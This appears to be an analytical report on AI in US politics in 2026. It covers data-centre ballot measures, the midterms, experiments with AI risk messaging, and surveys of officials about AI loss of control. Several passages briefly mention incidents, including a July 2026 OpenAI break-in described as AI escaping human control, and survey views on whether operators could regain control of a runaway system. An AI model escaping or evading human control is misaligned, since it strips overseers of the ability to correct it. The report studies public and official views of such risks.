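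Some opposition to data centres seems to be about AI more broadly. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a *Newsweek* panel that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard focus group participants call them "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance.

In a similar test by AIPI in June, 57% of voters chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI rules. When the data centre came with AI guardrails, support for a ban fell to 38%, and 47% would have allowed it. The guardrails would not have reduced noise or water use, so about a fifth of voters seem to have had objections that AI rules could address. But the package included retraining for workers as well as protection against extreme risks, and the result doesn't show which of these changed people's minds.

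Some voters in the campaign were also concerned about control in the sense of having more say over what happened to them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control". In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited data centres themselves. A project unrelated to AI, such as a new motorway, could have prompted the same concern.

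### Local ballot measures

Voters chose to restrict data centres almost everywhere they could decide directly. Lundry, who ran a website tracking the results, counted 47 local measures in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and received 73% of about 260,000 votes. Mills counted 40 wins out of 41.

Persily saw little difference between the Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to concerns about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's decision to rezone some 546 acres for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

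The size of the majority depended on what voters were deciding. In ten advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres in their area, the restrictive side averaged 81%. In five votes on general procedures, such as requiring a public vote on large developments, it averaged 51%. The restrictive side's one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

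This may be a bad sign for AI safety laws, which mostly consist of procedures such as tests, reviews and incident reports. People who tell a pollster they want safety reviews may be less enthusiastic when they vote on the details. But five local measures are a small sample, and rules for all large developments affect people who don't object to data centres.

### Candidates and campaign money

There is no good evidence that AI safety decided any race on 3 November. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included tough positions on data centres in their platforms. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centres and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling the Republican senator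 Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about five points.

According to CBS News (2026), Ohio voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Brown, the Democrat, though not necessarily because of data centres. Nationally, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby. Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans split this way, and all vote for their own party whatever it promises. Of the 149 opponents, 87 (58%) would vote Democratic, compared with 13 of the other 51 people (25%). An exit poll would show a strong link between data centres and voting even though the issue changed no votes.

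CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concludes that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, but notes that most Republicans who voted shared that opposition and still mostly chose Republican candidates. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll for Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground races. Climate Power has an interest in that result, and an advantage on an issue does not necessarily win votes.

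Campaign advertising gives grounds for doubt. *Reason* reports that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats could not use the issue to stand out. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more likely to run such advertisements.

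The first explanation has some support. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis which found that candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026. Republicans were more negative than Democrats. Abbott endorsed an audit of data centre development before the election. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had generally supported data centres but imposed new rules on them after the Republican candidate attacked him for being too favourable to technology firms. Shapiro won another term and Abbott lost.

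The results of the AI industry's election spending also don't show whether people voted on AI. Leading the Future, a political network funded by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with roughly $100 million, according to Mills. Its affiliates backed both Republicans and Democrats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Voters may have rejected these groups' views on AI, or they may have known nothing about them and voted on prices and the president. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, and many Republican candidates would have lost however much anyone spent on them.

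Few people had based their vote on AI, but voters still wanted the winners to act on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, Buchanan said, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question presupposed that Democrats should crack down on some industry, but the answer suggests that legislators could regulate AI companies without much risk of angering voters.

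## Experiments on how risk messages change opinion

Warnings about AI change what people say about it, but usually only slightly, and there is little sign that the change lasts or leads people to act. In experiments so far, warnings about extinction haven't consistently reduced concern about bias, misinformation or job loss. These results matter to campaigners because few voters treated AI safety as a priority in the 2026 midterms, and a better message might change that. They also matter to the campaigners' critics, many of whom think warnings about extinction do harm.

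### The distraction argument

Critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage that AI is already doing. This complaint became prominent in 2023, the year of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi note in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that some critics also say such talk suits technology companies. Companies would presumably rather discuss hypothetical future systems than current harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified people.

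*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For this to be true of legislation, political leaders would have to be focusing on future AI because of talk of existential risk, and that focus would have to detract from work on present harms. The paper finds these claims largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction.

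This trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can test whether mentioning extinction reduces attention to present harms, at least in individual people.

### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

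One group of participants saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about AI's immediate dangers, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every group.

Participants then rated possible effects of AI on up to three scales: how capable AI is of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how big their impact would be. In the June experiment, participants rated catastrophic harms well below immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. It is odd that people rated the impact of a catastrophe no higher than that of misinformation. Many of them probably gave everything a high impact rating.

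None of the three questions measured how worried people were. The ratings show only that respondents thought present harms were more likely, although Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that they are "much more worried" about present risks.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
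|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Differences in points from people who saw no headlines, 2024. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.*

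The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four hypotheses would look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

If extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only fall in the table is the 0.42 points in May, which just misses significance after correction. The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11. Based on the published significance level, the true effect in June was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, although a very small one is possible. However, the May participants rated one statement about each kind of risk, while the June participants rated several, and half of the May participants were British. The June result therefore can't rule out a distraction effect in Britain.

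The warnings made AI seem slightly more dangerous. The average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in four moving up one point. In the June experiment, which measured capability on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31. That is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that their capability question, which produced the study's clearest effect, mixed up likelihood and impact, because respondents rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm.

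In February, the extinction headlines also raised the rating for immediate harms, the opposite of what distraction would predict, though this effect was weaker in June. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That seems a reasonable starting point for individual opinion, but the study gives much less reason to assume it for institutions.

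### Why institutions may differ

Survey ratings can fail to show that one risk is distracting from another, because a person can rate both highly but a legislature has a limited number of days. Suppose a state committee has ten days for hearings on AI. Every member rates biased hiring software and rogue AI at 8 out of 10, both before and after a famous scientist warns of extinction. After the warning, the committee spends four days on rogue AI that it would otherwise have spent on hiring software. The members' ratings would show no distraction, even though people rejected by the software would have lost four days of hearings on their problem. A newspaper with one technology reporter could shift its coverage in the same way.

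*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly argues that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

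The effect on a legislature could also go the other way. A scare about rogue AI might lead the committee to hold five extra days of hearings, some of them on hiring software. Finding out which happens requires evidence about officials themselves, such as bills, hearing records or an experiment in which researchers emailed state legislators.

### Longer warnings

Five headlines take a minute or two to read, so the effects might have been small because people read so little. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used much longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they paid Americans on Prolific to read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One passage compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers analysed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

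After reading this "Doomsday" packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Readers also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

Surprisingly for a text about catastrophic risks, the packet had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI. But the test was poor. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition, and if people found the second set harder to agree with, that would hide a real increase in concern. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, so that result needs some caution too. The researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the 718 participants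 who read neutral explainers would have helped, because that group answered the same two sets of questions.

Expectations about whether AI would match or replace human workers did stay the same, with the evidence favouring no change by about seven to one. A long warning about catastrophe didn't make people play down the threat to jobs, which agrees with the Zurich experiments.

The study mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' answers. Some explainers said that nobody understands how AI models "think", while others said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The difference in wording had little or no effect on almost all of the answers, including those about losing control. At least in a single sitting, a text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it uses human terms.

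A live event can expose people to even more of the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares wrote the study together, so Soares helped measure his own persuasiveness.

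About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

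This audience was not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 students about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. Opinion may have shifted in between, but people who choose to attend an evening talk with that title are probably unusually worried to begin with.

The study also had no control group, such as people who attended a talk about something else. Respondents answered the same question twice within a couple of hours, and some may have felt they were supposed to give a higher number the second time. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If the least convinced were the most likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the result overstates the talk's effect.

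Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, but it makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before.

### Pictures, pollution and competition with China

Seeing film images of AI in an experiment seems to have little effect on people's opinions. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Americans who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Adding pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference. Films may still influence opinion, because most participants had probably seen plenty of fictional killer robots already and would have learned nothing new from another picture.

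Reassuring messages can change views on policy as well. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Companies could therefore use the same techniques as campaigners and have more money to spend on them.

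There is less experimental evidence on presenting AI as an arms race. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey experiment and concludes that a warning about the dangers of such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs. A more recent poll, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), reports that voters preferred safety rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But the poll had no comparison group that heard nothing about China, so it can't show how many voters the argument about China turned against safety rules.

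### Jobs and children against extinction

Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

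The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI. The paper treats extinction as a serious risk, so its authors had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose, but they had already argued on psychological grounds that it would.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about jobs and children have the most potential to "mobilize" people, but they didn't measure whether anyone acted. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the best and worst of four messages, so each person saw each of the 18 messages about three times. The paper describes the choice in one place as which message would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and in another as which they found most compelling. These criteria differ, because a person can find a message compelling without acting on it.

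The method also produces only a ranking of themes, so it doesn't show how strongly any of the 18 messages would move people to protest, or whether they would at all. Every respondent saw messages, so there is no baseline.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's score. For example, the mental health theme would have scored about average without a message about an AI therapist. But existential risk did poorly in nearly every demographic group, which makes the result less likely to be an accident of who answered.

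Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings about extinction fail:

- People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth. A scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster therefore feels unrealistic to them.
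- People engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The paper's own results don't fit the first reason well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although such weapons also remind people of death. In focus groups about children, participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. If thoughts of death put people off, these themes should also have done poorly.

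The second reason is more plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public expects AI to progress more slowly than experts do, which is consistent with people underestimating exponential growth. But this doesn't show that people would act if someone corrected their forecasts.

The third reason fits best, because jobs and children are part of most people's lives. Yet the focus groups suggest that even a personal threat may not lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, and responding to the message that way does not help a campaign for new laws.

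Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also cite Google searches as evidence of behavior. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, peaking in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered a teenager's suicide. The researchers rightly call this evidence limited, since a search may reflect curiosity more than a wish for new laws.

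The paper proposes mobilising people over everyday harms in the hope that the resulting laws also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, an outcry over chatbots and children could lead to compulsory safety testing and independent audits, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. The paper acknowledges that it could instead lead to age limits on chatbots. Focusing on present harms might also draw attention away from extinction, which is nearly the reverse of the distraction argument, and the message test can't settle whether this happens either.

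The July 2026 break-ins gave campaigners a concrete example of AI escaping human control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The most successful message began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI break-in, and finally to future catastrophe. Engagious reports that this worked with both sexes and both ideologies. This order is a sensible way to deal with people's lack of personal reference points, but focus groups are too small to show whether the order matters or whether the break-in alone would have worked as well.

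### From opinion to action

The best test of whether a message leads to action concerns job losses. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read either no statement or one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity. The balanced statement combined the two.

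| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

*Percentage points, compared with people who read no statement.*

Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention to about 71% but made people no more willing to sign. According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential". This is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the pessimistic one, which is the closest of the three to a campaigner's warning.

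People's stated willingness to sign the petition was a poor guide to whether they signed it. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did when the survey ended with a link to the real petition on Change.org. The inconvenience of leaving the survey for another website may explain part of the gap, but contacting a legislator takes more effort than that. The gap also casts doubt on any study that measures mobilisation by asking people what would make them act.

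The effect on policy views did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups. If the groups were still roughly equal in size, each had around 750 people, enough to probably detect an effect as large as the original 6.7 points but not one half that size. A US presidential election and the collapse of Germany's government also took place between the two surveys. About half of these participants said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

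This experiment doesn't necessarily contradict *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which jobs were the most mobilising theme, because a theme can mobilise people more than five others and still not persuade anyone to sign a petition. The job-loss statement also came from a politician, whom many people would distrust, and it didn't make respondents think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. By Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning, the statement may have lacked the personal connection that makes people engage. Polls likewise find that people are more likely to expect fewer jobs in the country than to fear for their own.

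The pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses mostly if they had started out optimistic, since people who already expected the worst had little to learn from it. The Harvard talk similarly had the most effect on newcomers. A warning may therefore bring slightly worried people closer to the average without giving the most worried people, who are presumably the most likely to act, any new reason to act.

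That would explain how these results can all be true. Suppose Dana, the hypothetical bus driver, reads five headlines about extinction and raises her estimate of the danger from 5% to 7%. She has no reason to think deepfakes or layoffs have become less of a problem, so her answers about those stay the same. She already supported compulsory safety tests, and paying her rent is still a more pressing concern, so she doesn't contact her senator. A researcher would still be correct to record that the headlines had increased her fear of losing control of AI.

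## Surveys of officials and legislators

When researchers question US national security officials in confidence, more officials name misuse of AI as a leading threat than name loss of human control over it. Elected officials may think the same, but nobody seems to have asked them. Surveys of legislators have covered jobs, privacy, bias and who should regulate AI, and the results show more about party differences than about how much legislators fear AI.

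Confidential surveys are useful because politicians speaking publicly about AI also have to please voters, donors and party leaders. But few officials answer surveys, and those who do may be unusually interested in AI.

### National security practitioners

The most detailed evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 American practitioners more than 70 questions and published the results in September 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials.

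The median respondent put the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but a quarter of respondents said 15% or less and another quarter said 75% or more.

The same people ranked what they saw as the top three threats that AI poses to US national security. Most (72%) included adversaries misusing AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%. Another 39% chose "Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems", the same share that chose security flaws in AI systems.

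Many respondents apparently didn't expect AI operating outside human control to be a disaster, which may explain why they gave it a one-in-three chance but left it out of the top three threats. While 87% put the chance of it happening within ten years at 10% or more, only 26% gave odds that high for AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050. The catastrophe question also covered more than twice as long a period and included any kind of catastrophe AI might cause. A majority put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct in the next 50 years below 1%.

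Many respondents were therefore probably picturing something that people would survive and might reverse. The phrase "operates outside human control" is loose enough that it could describe an AI agent that a company forgot to switch off. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, such a case might count only as a "deviation". The 33% is not an estimate of the chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

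The ranking also depended on the subject. When the question was about military use of AI, the leading concern was that AI would speed up operational decisions until human commanders couldn't keep up, which 62% put in their top three. This is close to a gradual loss of control, because commanders would formally remain in charge but would approve decisions too quickly to examine them. Weapons that kill without human authorization came second, ahead of adversaries using AI to erode American superiority. People may think of enemies when asked about "threats to US national security" and of control when asked about their own side's weapons.

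Respondents also chose limits they would want on military and security uses of AI. Nearly all (96%) thought only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems on its own. Far fewer (56%) supported banning weapons that kill without human authorization.

A smaller group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered a question closer to the strict meaning of loss of control. It was about how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 48% thought it depended entirely on how the system was built, and 26% (about 11 people) were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The IST report's opening discussion gives some of these percentages but not the number of respondents.

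In their written comments, some respondents described people losing control of AI without noticing, as managers forget which tasks they have handed to it and "what human skills atrophied". Several pointed out that the government has no procedure for acting on a warning sign. Respondents were divided on whether reliable signs would precede AI with human-level knowledge in all fields, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical. A vocal minority rejected the whole discussion of human-level AI and superintelligence, which some of them saw as a way for companies to attract investment.

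### How the acceptable-risk comparison works

In IST's survey, 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. The idea of comparing estimated risk with acceptable risk comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and whether they were low enough to go ahead.

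The comparison uses two questions. One asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The other asked what level of catastrophic risk would be worth accepting for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Respondents answered both by choosing a range, such as 1% to 5%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then checked whether each person's estimate of the risk was higher than, lower than or in the same range as the risk that person would accept.

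The result measures how many people find the risk too high, not how high they think it is. For example, a retired colonel who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% but would accept no more than 0.5% would count as above their own limit. A diplomat who thinks the chance is 10% but would accept 25% would count as below theirs, even though the diplomat's estimate is five times the colonel's.

Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a usable answer to both questions. About 25 of them (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) put it in the same range, and 22 (39%) put it in a lower one. The 61% combines the first two groups, but people whose two answers fell in the same range could be on either side of their limit. Someone who estimates 2% and would accept 4%, for example, has chosen "1% to 5%" twice. IST's report goes further in places, claiming that "most" respondents think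 the risk already exceeds their threshold, but only 45% of the 56 gave answers that show this, which is less than a quarter of all 111.

The answer scale also pushes the result upwards. Anyone who chose the lowest range as their limit had to give an estimate at or above it, because there was no lower range to choose. The most common limit, which 35% of respondents chose, was under 1%. Many of them would have counted towards the 61% even if they thought a catastrophe almost impossible.

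When asked how much risk society should accept, 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a figure, and 12% were willing to accept a chance of 20% or more. Even if the 56 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 points, so the true share could be slightly under half.

The question also isn't specifically about loss of control, since terrorists using AI to make a pathogen could cause the same number of deaths. But *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili at the launch event describing the 61% as a finding about humans losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili also called respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 33%.

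Respondents who found the risk too high didn't necessarily want to slow down. When choosing between speed and safety in AI development, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritized it, 29% favoured speed, and 38% wanted a balance. Some may believe that if the United States slowed down, a rival would build the same systems, leaving the risk unchanged. Most respondents also supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, which would fit this explanation because such agreements would bind other countries too.

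### Who answered, and when

The respondents are not representative of US national security officials. IST recruited them through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. About 32% of the 350 people it invited took part, which is a good rate for such senior people, but a high response rate can't make up for an unrepresentative list of invitations. Officials who rarely think about AI had little chance of being included. Among respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise.

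IST partnered on the survey with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with an interest in showing that officials are worried. That interest could have influenced the choice of questions, and the acceptable-risk comparison is useful to a campaigner. However, a campaigner probably would not have wanted the survey to show that misuse ranks far above ceding agency to AI, or that most respondents put the risk of extinction below 1%. According to IST's report, its authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

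Other features of the survey may have affected the answers. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which tends to favor options near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt pressure to seem thoughtful. IST also offered each person $150, though this probably mattered little to senior respondents.

The survey's timing matters more. IST collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili points out in Mauro's article that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed just before the OpenAI incident became public, on 21 July. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. IST's report discusses these incidents alongside the survey results, so a reader could easily mistake the 33% for a reaction to them. The figure reflects what these practitioners thought beforehand, and it will be most useful if IST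 asks the same people again.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of elected officials go back further but cover loss of control less. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew random samples of people elected to run counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The study's description of the sample doesn't include a response rate. Their jurisdictions were somewhat larger, better educated and more Democratic than the national median.

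The surveys asked how AI would affect 17 things between 2025 and 2050, and each official saw ten of them, chosen at random. Across both survey years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% worse data privacy and security, 59% more political polarization and 48% fewer local jobs. The list also included inequality, discrimination, health, democracy and innovation, but not loss of control or human extinction. The item closest to a global catastrophe was war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely.

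The omission is a little surprising, because the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on existential risk, paid for the surveys. Officials who feared that AI would escape control could say so only indirectly, for instance when asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 would be good or bad. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, while the share expecting a positive one fell from 37% to 22%.

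Support for regulating AI also rose, from 56% to 74%. It went from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT may explain the increase, but different officials answered each year, and there was a lot of other AI news between the surveys.

Officials' expectations about specific harms changed less clearly. About a fifth or more of officials answered "I don't know" to some questions, and the results depended on how Hatz and colleagues counted those answers. When they treated them as neutral, they found no significant change in any of the 17 items. When they instead estimated what the undecided officials would have answered, expectations about AI's effects on the country became significantly more negative.

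The surveys also included a small experiment. Before the question about the period up to 2100, a random subset of officials read a reminder that children born in their community today might still be alive then. The reminder had no significant effect on their answers. It didn't mention any danger, so this result shows little about how officials would respond to a warning.

These results are now out of date. In the surveys, 57% of officials thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, but by November 2026 many local governments were in disputes over data centres, as in Wilmington, Ohio.

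### British MPs in 2023

Between 3 and 31 May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British members of parliament (MPs) online, about one in six members of the House of Commons. Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals, commissioned the poll. Its report, *MP survey 2023* (2023), describes the sample as representative of the House but gives no response rate. The questions covered optimism about AI, jobs, fairness, the speed of development, and uses such as financial scoring and disinformation. Of the MPs surveyed, 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

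Only 6% of MPs thought existing regulators had the skills needed to regulate AI, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), and Verdict reports that 69% lacked confidence in them. Confidence was similarly low in both main parties, at 7% of Conservative and 6% of Labour MPs, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*. The samples were so small that each of these party percentages represents only a few people.

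The most widespread worry reported in coverage of the poll was about how people use AI. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. An MP worried about the speed of development might have been thinking of loss of control, but could just as easily have been thinking of constituents losing their jobs.

The poll is also a poor guide to what British MPs think now. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI on 30 May 2023, the day before the poll closed, so nearly all the MPs probably answered before the statement made headlines. The 2024 general election then replaced about half of the MPs.

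### State legislators and party

State legislators from both parties shared a general concern about AI's risks in 2021 and 2022 but disagreed about what to do. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

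Asked to choose between two views of AI, 73% of legislators (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) chose the view that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. The other view was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and those risks will be fairly easy to address. "Social and ethical risks" could mean anything from biased hiring software to AI that nobody can switch off, so the result doesn't show which risks the legislators had in mind. Almost all of them (96%) wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait.

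The parties may agree less than they appear to. The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of up to roughly 18 points could easily be due to chance, and a real difference of 10 or 15 points might well have gone undetected.

Legislators differed widely by party on some questions. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of building government expertise in AI. When legislators ranked whom to listen to on AI policy, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did, but both parties ranked academics similarly on specific issues such as ethics and security.

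Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI bills in three states did or didn't become partisan. They identify four things that can set the parties against each other: how supporters define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls under.

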